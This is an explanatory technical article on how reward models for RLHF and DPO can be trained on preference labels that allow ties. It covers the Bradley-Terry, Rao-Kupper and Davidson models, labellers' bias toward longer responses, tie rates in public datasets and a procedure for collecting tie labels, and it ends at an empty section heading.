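# Training reward models on preference labels that allow ties, from weak, human and strong labellers

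## What a reward model learns from a preference label

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score, with higher scores for better responses. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind most AI assistants. People or other models, called labellers, compare pairs of responses, and each verdict is a preference label. Developers train the reward model to score responses in agreement with these labels, then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Under forced choice, the labeller must pick a winner for every pair. Other schemes also allow a tie, for when the two responses are equally good or the labeller cannot tell which is better.

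One prompt in MultiPref, a public dataset of preference labels, asks for recipes for five blue-coloured cocktails. The first response begins with a Blue Hawaiian and its ingredients. The second begins with a remark that blue cocktails add a vibrant touch, then gives its five recipes. One annotator prefers the first response and another prefers the second. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses the pair to illustrate a difference in stylistic taste.

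Suppose a trainer asks only one labeller about this pair, and the labeller picks the first response. The labeller may firmly prefer plain lists, or may have seen no difference and clicked on one response to get to the next task. The label is the same in both cases, and the same as it would be for a pair whose second response was gibberish. A forced choice records which response the labeller picked, but not how strongly they preferred it or whether they had any preference at all. It also hides the difference between people who disagree and people who are all indifferent, which *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* treats as a conceptual distinction.

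Pairs like this occur in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows two responses that ChatGPT once gave him to compare. Their content is so similar that he uses them to illustrate how noisy preference data can be.

### From pairs to scores

A typical reward model is a language model with one part added. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model, and adds a layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Training then needs a rule that connects these numbers to the labels.

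Call the two responses A and B, and their scores r(A) and r(B). The reward margin is the difference between them:

d = r(A) − r(B)

The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 and which people have long used to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers A to B at

P(A preferred) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

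where σ is the logistic function. A margin of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the margin grows.

Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −ln σ(d) for a pair labelled "A" and −ln σ(−d) for a pair labelled "B". This is logistic regression on the score difference d.

The gradient of the loss determines how strongly each label changes the margin d. A label for A pushes d up with a gradient of size 1 − σ(d), and a label for B pushes it down with a gradient of size σ(d). The higher the probability the model already assigns to a label, the less effect that label has.

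| Margin d | Probability of A | Loss if label is A | Loss if label is B | Pull if label is A | Pull if label is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 up | 0.50 down |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 up | 0.73 down |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 up | 0.95 down |

Labels on close pairs gain relative influence as training proceeds. Early on, most margins are near zero, so a label on the cocktail pair pulls about as hard as a label on a pair with an obvious winner. Once the model has separated the obvious pairs by a margin of about 3, their informative labels pull with a force of only 0.05. If the model has rightly kept the cocktail pair's margin near zero, that pair's arbitrary label still pulls with a force of 0.5, ten times the force of a label on an obvious pair.

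### Only differences count

The loss contains only d, so adding 10 to the score of every response does not change the loss. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The labels therefore do not determine whether a score of 4 on a cocktail prompt is better or worse than a score of 2 on a tax question.

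The labels also don't indicate whether a response is good. As Lambert notes, the chosen response in a pair is often just the less bad one, and both may be wrong. Likewise, a tie indicates only that d should be near zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are useless.

The size of a margin is also hard to interpret, because it depends on label noise as well as on the difference in reward. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level q, so that the preference probability becomes σ(difference in reward / q). If the true difference is 2, labellers pick the better response 88% of the time when q = 1 and 62% of the time when q = 4. Win-or-lose labels reveal only the ratio of the difference to q, so a fitted margin of 0.5 might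 mean a small difference that labellers judged carefully or a large one that they judged badly. The standard model cannot separate the two because it uses the same noise level for every prompt.

### Coin tosses and leaning labellers

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions that would justify making the probability of a correct label depend on the margin. It assumes that each response has a fixed true value, and that each labeller perceives this value with some personal error and picks whichever response seems better. If the differences between these errors follow a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results. Real labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values, among other things (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). But the analysis of ties needs much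 less than the full model, only that accuracy falls towards 50% as the true difference shrinks.

The number of labels this makes wrong depends on both the labeller and the responses. Sun and colleagues work through a theoretical case in which one model writes both responses to a prompt and the true values follow a bell curve. The share of labels that name the better response rises with the product of the variance of the true values and the square of the labeller's sensitivity to differences, from about 67.5% when the product is 1 to about 84% when it is 10. These figures were not measured on real labellers, but they suggest that a trainer who samples two similar answers from one model should expect many wrong labels, even from attentive people.

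When a pair is exactly even, neither label is wrong, and a labeller forced to choose is in effect tossing a coin. This does limited damage if the toss is fair. If p is the share of labels that go to A, the average pull on the margin d over many labels is p − σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = p. A fair toss gives p = 0.5, so the margin settles at zero, the correct value for an even pair.

Reward-modelling datasets rarely contain many labels for the same pair, and each response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public leaderboards, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times. A single label for A pushes the margin up for as long as training continues, and a large network can memorise the label. Partly for this reason, trainers usually pass over the data only once. Without repeated labels for each pair, the model has to average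 across different pairs that share some feature, so the averaging depends on how many such pairs there are.

If fair coin tosses decide the labels for 100 evenly matched pairs in which one response is longer, the longer response will typically get between 45% and 55% of the labels, which corresponds to a spurious margin of up to about 0.2 in either direction. This error is variance, so more data reduces it, typically to about 0.02 with 10,000 pairs.

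Suppose that labellers who see no difference in quality pick the longer response 60% of the time. The reward model's margin settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the longer response. More data makes the estimate of this margin more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Training an assistant against this reward model then rewards it for padding its answers.

If labellers favour whichever response appears first, and the trainer shuffles the order, the preference helps each response equally often and averages out into noise. It causes bias only if order correlates with something else, for instance if the newer model's response always comes first. Shuffling does not average out a preference for length, because the longer response is longer in either position.

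There is fairly good evidence that labellers favour longer responses, but less agreement on how much this matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. The human data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) show a consistent but modest preference for length. For large models acting as judges, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this preference as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is correct. A judge with no length preference should score about zero.

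Labellers can be right to prefer a longer response. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one constructed to be better in 99.3% of cases. Human judges picked the better output 66.9% of the time, but with so much overlap nobody can tell whether they were rewarding length or content. *JudgmentBench* then regenerated outputs to reverse which was longer, but this did not cleanly separate the two, because rewriting a text to a word count may also change its quality. A trainer who suppresses every association with length therefore risks discarding something that labellers were right to value. Evenly matched pairs are useful because if labellers still lean towards the longer response, a difference in quality cannot explain it.

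### DPO and its implicit reward

Much of the research on ties uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to train the assistant directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a response as β ln(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and a frozen reference copy give to the response, and β is a constant. A response therefore has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. DPO uses the same logistic loss, with d as the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the arguments above take the same form. A forced label on an even pair still produces a gradient proportional to 0.5 at d = 0, but here it makes the assistant itself more likely to write one of two equally good answers and less likely to write the other.

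The implicit reward tends to be less accurate than a separate reward model on data unlike the training set. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on the same datasets, using language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the preferred response higher. On data resembling the training set, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the separate model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

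But separate reward models do not always do better than implicit rewards. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit rewards depend more on a response's exact wording, and so do worse when it is paraphrased or translated. When they moved from general prompts to mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well as separate ones or better. Many DPO studies also do not measure ranking accuracy. Khorasani and colleagues, for example, mainly report how often a judge model prefers the finished assistant's answers. So when ties help in a DPO experiment, that is a reason to expect them to help a separate reward model, but it does not show by how much.

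### Three choices for the trainer

A trainer must first decide whether to forbid ties, collect and discard them, or train on them. Discarding them can distort the reward model, because ties cluster where responses are hardest to separate. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models, the median tie rate was 21.1% among pairs of models that users otherwise found nearly equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses how a model without ties mismeasures the strength of preferences, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, criticises the standard Bradley-Terry loss for often giving tied pairs sizeable margins. Both instead use models that assign ties their own probability. Some methods also try to recover the missing information afterwards. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example,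 describes a DPO variant that treats labels favouring the worse response separately from pairs that never had a clear winner.

The trainer must also choose who labels the pairs, which can be a small language model, a person or a large model acting as judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) follows a set-up by Tao and Li (2025) in which a small model learns from a batch of human labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model. Such a weak labeller, meaning one less capable than the model in training or less accurate than the alternatives, is cheap and has sometimes matched human labels. Lambert considers it unsettled whether people or large models are the better labellers: academic work finds that labels from large models perform comparably, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders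 do not know what mixture they use. The choice of labeller also matters for ties, because a less accurate one will find more pairs too close to call, including some with a real winner that it missed.

Holding back some labelled pairs and counting how often the reward model agrees with them is a convenient test, but it misses biases that also affect the held-back labels. If the labellers favoured longer responses in the training pairs, they favoured them in the held-back pairs too, so a reward model that has learned to prefer length will score higher for it. Detecting the bias requires pairs from other sources, labellers or models.

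## Collecting labels when ties are allowed

Trainers usually add a tie option to the labelling form to learn when two responses deserve equal scores. Labellers choose it in at least five situations, and in only some of these does a tie mean that the responses deserve equal scores.

Two responses may tie because both are good or because both are bad. If both give the correct height of Mount Everest, a reader who wanted the number has no reason to prefer either one. The same is true if each gives the height of another mountain. The reward margin d should be close to zero in both cases, so the distinction matters mainly to whoever manages the data. When both responses are bad, more labels won't help, and the prompt needs better responses.

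In other pairs, one response is better, but by too little for the labeller to see. Then d should be small but not exactly zero. Or the labeller clearly sees that one response is more accurate and the other is easier to follow. Another labeller who cares more about accuracy might have a firm preference, so a margin of zero here is a compromise between people. Finally, the labeller may be unable to judge, as most people would be with two proofs in advanced mathematics. That tie is no evidence about d. One proof may be correct and the other worthless, in which case the label is a false tie, meaning a tie given to a pair in which one response is better in a way the labeller missed.

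Even someone who reads both responses may be unable to tell which of these happened. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a version of DPO that accepts ties, reproduces a pair of Chatbot Arena responses to a user who asked for the height of Mount Everest. One response gives the figure in a single sentence. The other gives the same figure and adds the mountain's location, the origin of its name and its popularity with climbers. The user saw no obvious difference. They may have checked only the number, or they may have liked the detail as much as they disliked the length.

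### What each answer format keeps

How much of this survives in the data depends on the answers that the form offers.

| Format | Both good | Both bad | Too close to see | Criteria conflict | Unable to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Arbitrary winner | Arbitrary winner | Faint lean or arbitrary winner | Labeller's own weighting | Arbitrary winner |
| A, B or tie | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
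| A, B, tie or both bad | Tie | Both bad | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| A, B, both good or both bad | Both good | Both bad | Either "both" answer | Either "both" answer | No fitting answer |
| Graded strength with a midpoint | Midpoint | Midpoint | "Slightly better" or midpoint | Midpoint | Midpoint |
| A separate score for each response | Equal high scores | Equal low scores | Equal if the scale is coarse | Depends on the weights | Arbitrary scores |

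*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote that A is better, that B is better, that the two tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a visitor who is torn can't fall back on a model's reputation. BigCodeArena, a similar site for programming tasks, also separates "Tie" from "Both Bad". The "Both Bad" option identifies pairs in which both responses failed, but "Tie" still covers two excellent answers as well as two that the visitor couldn't check.

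A graded scale might run from "A is much better" through "about the same" to "B is much better". Labellers who notice a faint difference can record it instead of choosing "tie", and trainers can turn the grades into training targets. But strength of preference is different from confidence. A labeller can be certain that A is slightly better, or suspect that A is much better and have no way to check. Labellers who can't tell which is better also tend to choose the midpoint, so a graded form needs a "cannot judge" answer as much as a three-option form does.

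With separate scores, the labeller rates each response alone and the trainer compares the scores afterwards. A tie occurs when two responses get the same score, without the labeller choosing it.

### How common ties are

UltraFeedback is a widely used preference dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four model-written responses to each. GPT-4 scored every response, and the six possible pairs per prompt make about 383,000 pairs in all. Guo and colleagues counted the ties in this dataset and in two others:

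| Dataset | Judge | What counts as a tie | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Identical overall scores | 17.0% |
| UltraFeedback Binarized | GPT-4 | Identical overall scores | 12.1% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena conversations | Site visitors | A visitor's vote | 29.4% |

The figures for UltraFeedback depend heavily on its scoring rule. Each overall score is a weighted combination of ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well the response expresses uncertainty. A more truthful response can therefore tie with a more helpful one, even though a judge comparing the two directly might clearly prefer one.

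UltraFeedback Binarized, a subset that trainers often use for DPO, stores a winner even for pairs with tied scores. One of its prompts asks what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both responses answer ballet and describe her as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. The first adds that its confidence is 95%. GPT-4 scored both responses 8.5, but the dataset lists the first as preferred. A trainer who downloads the pairs without the scores would take this for an ordinary preference.

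People did vote for ties on Chatbot Arena, but the rate depends on how one counts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and a tenth of those pairs had rates above 22.9%. Guo and colleagues' rate is higher, at 29.4%. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because pairs with a clear favourite tended to attract more votes and so to pass the threshold. Guo and colleagues' count may also include "both are bad" votes, which they do not list separately.

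None of these figures isolates the effect of the instructions, since the prompts, responses and judges differ too. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) comes closer, because it tests two sets of instructions on the same 7,000 pairs with the same judge, GPT-5. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, largely because it used only about 20 different scores. When it saw both responses together and could answer A, B or tie, it called 3.9% of the pairs ties. Because the tie rate can depend this much on the instructions, it is a poor estimate of how many pairs in a dataset are evenly matched.

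The prompts also affect how often labellers choose a tie. In the experiments on arena-style sites in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), the difficulty and subjectivity of the question were better predictors of a tied vote than the closeness of the two models' ratings. Closely matched models do tie more often, but two models of very different ability will both answer an easy question correctly.

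### What two-option labels cannot reveal

With only two options, these differences disappear from the data, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not bring them back. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for a general model of labellers that does not assume Bradley-Terry or any other scoring rule. On a given pair, each labeller's true answer on any occasion is +1 for A, −1 for B or 0 for neither. Three quantities then describe the crowd:

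- μ is the average direction, meaning the share of answers for A minus the share for B.
- τ is lasting disagreement. It is the variance, from one labeller to the next, of each labeller's own average answer.
- α is the share of answers that favour neither response.

If the form doesn't allow ties, a labeller in the model whose answer is 0 picks A or B with equal probability. The share of labels for A is then (1 + μ)/2. This formula doesn't include τ or α, so the labels can be used to determine μ but not τ or α.

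Suppose a trainer shows the pair of cocktail answers to three large crowds of labellers. In the split crowd, half always prefer the plain list and half always prefer the chattier version. In the indifferent crowd, everyone finds the two equally good. In the wavering crowd, each labeller prefers one answer every time they look, but which one they prefer changes at random.

| | Split crowd | Indifferent crowd | Wavering crowd |
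|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labels for the plain list | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people disagree under forced choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person asked twice disagrees with themselves | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Share who answer "tie" when they can | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| τ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under forced choice, a trainer can't tell the three crowds apart, however many labels they buy, if each label comes from a new, anonymous person. Asking the same people twice identifies the split crowd. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, is exactly τ/2. For the split crowd, this is 50% minus 0%, so τ = 1. A tie option identifies the indifferent crowd but doesn't distinguish the other two, so the trainer needs both repeated questions and a tie option to tell all three apart.

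A lopsided result is ambiguous too. If 70% of forced labels go to A, then μ = 0.4. This could come from a crowd in which 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or from one in which 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% see no difference, because half of that 60% will pick A by chance. An assistant that always writes in the style of A would disappoint 30% of users in the first crowd and nobody in the second.

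The proof assumes that indifferent labellers choose by a fair coin flip because this is the most favourable assumption for forced choice. Real labellers' choices are biased. In the earlier example, indifferent labellers pick the longer response 60% of the time, so the forced labels show an apparent preference of μ = 0.2 for length. With a tie option, they would all answer "tie" and the trainer would see that μ is zero.

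The formula for τ assumes that a labeller's two answers are independent once their stable views are accounted for, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to hold a firmer opinion than they do. The quantity α combines ties, refusals, abstentions and pairs that the labeller considers impossible to compare, so a single "tie" button records how many answers favoured neither response, but not why.

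The larger obstacle is the number of answers needed. By the bound that Saravanan and colleagues use, estimating a single pair's α to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 answers, and most pairs get only one. They envisage collecting ordinary forced labels for most of the data and asking the richer questions on a smaller calibration subset. They tested the method only on simulated labellers, so their results show what each kind of question can reveal but don't measure how often real crowds are split or indifferent.

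### Where forced choice works well

Landesberg's experiment is also good evidence for pressing a labeller to decide. The data included a reference score for every response. In 3,662 of the pairs that GPT-5 had tied when scoring responses separately, about seven in eight, one response had a higher reference score, so by that standard the ties were false. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these pairs directly, it chose one in 97.9% of them and was right on 78.5%. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose scores were far apart. GPT-5 could still answer "tie", so this was not strict forced choice, but it shows that a labeller can often tell which response is better even when it has scored them equally.

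Landesberg wanted to choose the better of two responses. A system that has to show the user one of them must pick at random after a tie and will be right half the time, so any verdict that is right more often than that is an improvement. With direct comparison, the judge captured 61.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.1%, although 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response inflated the higher figure. The advantage was also less consistent in stricter tests with four candidate responses.

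The argument partly carries over to training. At a margin of zero, a label that is right 66.3% of the time pulls d in the correct direction with an average force of about 0.16, while a tie leaves d unchanged. A trainer who accepts false ties from a capable labeller therefore discards information. But the reference had a preference in all 3,662 pairs, so the experiment does not show what GPT-5 does with an even pair, where any verdict reflects either chance or bias. It also matters whether the errors on close pairs are random or favour a feature such as length, since only random errors average out. Landesberg did not train a model on the verdicts, so neither possibility has been ruled out.

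Another argument for ignoring ties comes from evaluation, where the aim is to find out which of two systems people prefer. Suppose 60 users prefer system A, 40 prefer system B and 100 call a tie. The evidence that users favour A is 60 votes against 40, however many ties there are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* argues formally that including ties cannot make a difference between the systems easier to detect, because a tie favours neither system. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side cuts A's share from 60% to 55% and makes its lead look more like chance. On Chatbot Arena data, for one of the closer comparisons, half-votes raised the number of judgments needed to detect a difference reliably from 186 to 300.

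*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that leaving models' ratings unchanged after a tie made predictions of later votes more accurate by a relative 1% to 3%, across four rating systems and three datasets. If most ties are caused by the question rather than by the models being equally able, treating ties as evidence of equal ability makes the ratings less accurate.

A reward model scores individual responses, and a tie on an easy question is good evidence of how to score them. Two correct answers to a simple sum deserve equal scores even if one came from a far stronger model. The trainer needs to know the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose two writing styles are compared, with 60 votes for the first, 40 for the second and 900 ties. Dropping the ties gives a Bradley-Terry margin of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Counting each tie as half a vote for each style gives ln(510/490),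 or about 0.04. Both margins have the right sign, which is all an evaluator needs, but a reward model trained without the ties would give the difference in style about ten times as much weight, even though 90% of the votes were ties.

### A procedure for collecting ties

Whether to offer a tie option depends on whether the labellers' ties are mostly genuine. A trainer can check this on a few hundred pairs before collecting the rest of the labels.

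1. **Write the tie instruction.** It should describe a test that the labeller can apply, for example: "Choose 'tie' if, after reading both responses in full, you would be equally happy to receive either." Give "both bad" and "cannot judge" their own buttons. Tell labellers what to do when one response is more accurate and the other is clearer, because otherwise some will choose by their own priorities and others will call a tie.

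2. **Mix in pairs with known answers.** Some should have a definite winner, such as a correct solution and a copy with one error in it. A tie on one of these is a false tie. Others should be even, such as two versions of a response that differ only in trivial wording, and here a steady preference for either version is a bias. Include errors that are hard to spot. Landesberg's judge was almost perfect on the pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response and right on only two-thirds of the close ones, so easy test pairs would make almost any labeller look reliable.

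3. **Repeat some pairs in reversed order.** Leave enough time for the labeller to forget the first answer. Someone who picks the same response twice has a preference, while someone who picks the same position twice has a habit. Two ties suggest a settled judgment. A tie followed by a winner suggests that the pair lies near the limit of what the labeller can distinguish.

4. **Check whether ties are saving effort.** A tie button is attractive to a labeller in a hurry, since it requires no decision. Warning signs are ties that come much faster than other answers, or that become more frequent towards the end of a session or on long responses. Removing the button does not make a hurried labeller careful. It turns the careless ties into careless winners, which are harder to find.

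5. **Ask for a winner on a sample of ties.** Take 200 ties on pairs where a more expert labeller has a clear preference, and have the original labellers choose a response after all. If they really could not tell the responses apart and have no shared bias, they will agree with the expert on about 100, and chance alone will rarely take the number outside the range from 86 to 114. Agreement on 150 would mean that they knew more than their ties suggested. The trainer should then tighten the instruction or add a "slightly better" answer before collecting the full dataset. Agreement on 60 would point to a shared bias against the better responses, and the trainer should look for whatever feature the chosen responses have in common.

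## Loss functions for tied labels

The loss function determines how tied labels affect the reward margin d. The simplest option is to drop the tied pairs. The trainer can also pick a winner for each tied pair, include the pair once in each order, or give it a training target of one half. The most complex option is to replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives ties their own probability.

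The choice of loss affects the scores even with unlimited data. Suppose a large crowd compares responses A and B, and about 47.5% prefer A, 41.5% call a tie and 10.9% prefer B. The margin between their scores that best fits these labels is 1.47, 1.00 or 0.77, depending on the loss.

### Dropping ties

A dropped tie adds nothing to the loss, so it doesn't change d. In the example, the model learns only from the people who chose a side, and the margin converges to ln(47.5/10.9), or 1.47.

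Large developers have often avoided training on tied or close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites two cases. For Llama 3, Meta ran DPO only on pairs whose chosen response was marked "significantly better" or "better", and discarded pairs of similar responses. For Qwen2, the developers sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest, which produced few close pairs.

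It is right to drop a tie that gives no evidence about d, such as a "cannot judge" answer on two proofs the labeller couldn't follow. Dropping ties is also reasonable when most of them are false. If the ties are genuine, dropping them removes the labels that would keep the margin near zero for evenly matched pairs, and the few people who chose a side then determine the margin.

### Forcing a winner

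A trainer can instead turn each tie into an ordinary label by naming A or B the winner. The loss is −ln σ(d) if A is the winner and −ln σ(−d) if B is. The margin d should be zero when the two responses are equally good, but at zero either label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 that moves d away from zero.

A tie can be broken by the labeller or by a coin toss. Asking the labeller to pick a winner makes sense if they can distinguish between responses they label as tied, as GPT-5 could in Landesberg's experiment, but any bias they have towards length can also affect the choice. A coin toss is unbiased, but it adds noise and no information. Its average gradient is σ(d) − ½, and averaging the loss over both orders gives the same gradient without the noise.

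### Balanced labels and a target of one half

Balanced labels count half of each tie as a win for A and half as a win for B. The loss is

L = −½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

and its gradient with respect to d is

σ(d) − ½ = ½ tanh(d/2)

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to analyse ties in DPO. The gradient with respect to the reward margin d is zero when the two rewards are equal, grows as about d/4 while the margin is small, and levels off at one half when the margin is large. At d = 1 it is 0.23. The gradient has the same sign as d, so training on a tie always pulls the margin towards zero, whichever response has the higher score.

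The loss on a tied pair never falls below ln 2 (about 0.69), even when the model correctly gives both responses the same reward. Adding ties can therefore raise the average training loss even if nothing is wrong.

There are several ways to implement balanced labels, and they are not quite interchangeable:

- Entering the pair in both orders, each with weight one half, gives exactly the loss above.
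- Entering it in both orders at full weight doubles the pull, to 0.46 at d = 1. Each tie then counts as two training pairs.
- Entering it once, in a random order, gives the right pull on average. This is how Moya and colleagues train, although their analysis averages over both orders. Each single label still pulls with a force of 0.5 at d = 0, and if the trainer makes several passes over the data without redrawing the order, a large network can memorise the toss.

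A soft label is a probability used as the training target in place of a winner. With target z, the loss is

L = −z ln σ(d) − (1 − z) ln σ(−d)

Setting z = ½ gives the balanced loss, term for term. The only difference is that a soft label needs a loss function that accepts fractions, while balanced labels work with code that expects a winner and a loser.

Both suit a trainer whose ties are mostly genuine and who doesn't want an extra parameter. In the example, A gets 47.5% plus half of 41.5%, about 68.3%, and the margin settles at 0.77. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) also proposes adding ties in DPO to reduce reliance on spurious features.

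Ties alone cannot train a reward model, because a model that gives every response the same score already minimises the loss. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of collapse in a model trained only on tied pairs.

A tie has a slightly different meaning in DPO. The implicit reward compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, so d = 0 means that training has left the ratio between the two responses' probabilities unchanged. If the reference model writes a short answer ten times as often as a long one, training on a tie between them pushes the model to keep that ratio at ten. Chen and colleagues show that an ideal DPO policy keeps the reference model's ratio on pairs where each response has an even chance of being preferred. They suggest ties therefore act as regularisation, keeping the model closer to its starting point.

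### The Rao-Kupper model

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties, since its two win probabilities add up to one. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended it to allow ties by assuming that judges cannot perceive very small differences.

Their derivation starts from the perceptual account of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the labeller perceives the margin as d + e, with a logistic error e, and picks A whenever this is above zero. Rao and Kupper added a threshold α. The labeller picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and calls a tie if it lies between. This gives

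P(A) = σ(d − α)

P(B) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

Papers usually state the model with a tie parameter ν = e^α, which is at least 1. The tie probability can then be rewritten as

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With ν = 1 the threshold is zero, ties have no probability, and the Bradley-Terry model returns. With ν = 3 the threshold is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the probabilities are:

| Margin d | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
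|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.016 |

The crowd in the example matches the row for d = 1, so this model recovers a margin of 1.00.

The loss is the negative logarithm of whichever probability matches the label. For a tie it is

L = −ln σ(d − α) − ln σ(−d − α) − ln(ν² − 1)

Differentiating with respect to d gives

σ(d + α) − σ(α − d) = P(A) − P(B)

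The gradient of the loss on a tie, with respect to the margin d, is therefore the probability of A minus the probability of B. It is zero at d = 0. At d = 1 it is 0.475 − 0.109, or about 0.37, so training lowers the margin. At d = −1 it is about −0.37, so training raises the margin.

This loss is closely related to balanced labels. As ν approaches 1, α approaches zero and the first two terms become −ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d), the Bradley-Terry loss for the same pair entered in both orders at full weight. The last term, −ln(ν² − 1), grows without limit, but it doesn't contain d, so for any fixed ν it has no effect on the scores. The two methods therefore behave alike on tied pairs, pulling the margin to zero from either side. If one pulls too hard, a trainer can reduce the weight on ties.

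The losses differ more on clear preferences. When a labeller picks A at d = 1, the gradient raising the margin has magnitude 0.27 under the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.52 under the Rao-Kupper loss with ν = 3. To give the label "A" a probability of 95%, the Bradley-Terry model needs a margin of 2.9 and the Rao-Kupper model needs 4.0. The larger gradient makes sense if labellers really do have a threshold for calling a tie, because choosing A when "tie" was an option is stronger evidence than choosing A when forced to choose.

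### Davidson's model

In 1970 Davidson objected that the Rao-Kupper model violates Luce's choice axiom. The axiom requires the odds of A against B to equal the ratio of the two responses' strengths, e^d, whether or not other answers are available. At d = 1 this ratio is 2.72, but the Rao-Kupper odds are 0.475/0.109, or 4.35.

Davidson kept the axiom and added one assumption about ties, that their probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

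P(tie) = 2ν √(P(A) × P(B))

The rest is algebra. For the odds to equal e^d, P(A) and P(B) must be k e^(d/2) and k e^(−d/2) for some k, so the tie probability is 2νk. Since the three must add up to one,

P(A) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

Here ν can be any non-negative number, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Papers often use the same letter for the Rao-Kupper parameter, but the two parameters are on different scales.

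Under Davidson with ν = 1, even pairs tie half the time, as they do under Rao-Kupper with ν = 3, but the probability of a tie falls more slowly as the gap d between the responses grows. At d = 3 it is still 30%, against 11% under Rao-Kupper. A tie is therefore weaker evidence that the responses are close, and it produces a smaller gradient. The gradient on a tied pair is ½ [P(A) − P(B)], which is 0.12 at d = 1. As ν approaches zero, it approaches σ(d) − ½, the gradient of balanced labels.

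Dropping ties also has different effects under the two models. If labellers follow Davidson's model, the odds among those who choose a side are still e^d, so dropping ties wastes data but doesn't distort the margin. If they follow Rao-Kupper, dropping ties exaggerates the margin, from 1.00 to 1.47 in the example. Given enough repeated labels on pairs of known difficulty, a trainer can check which model fits better by plotting how quickly the tie rate falls as pairs become more unequal.

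### One model under several names

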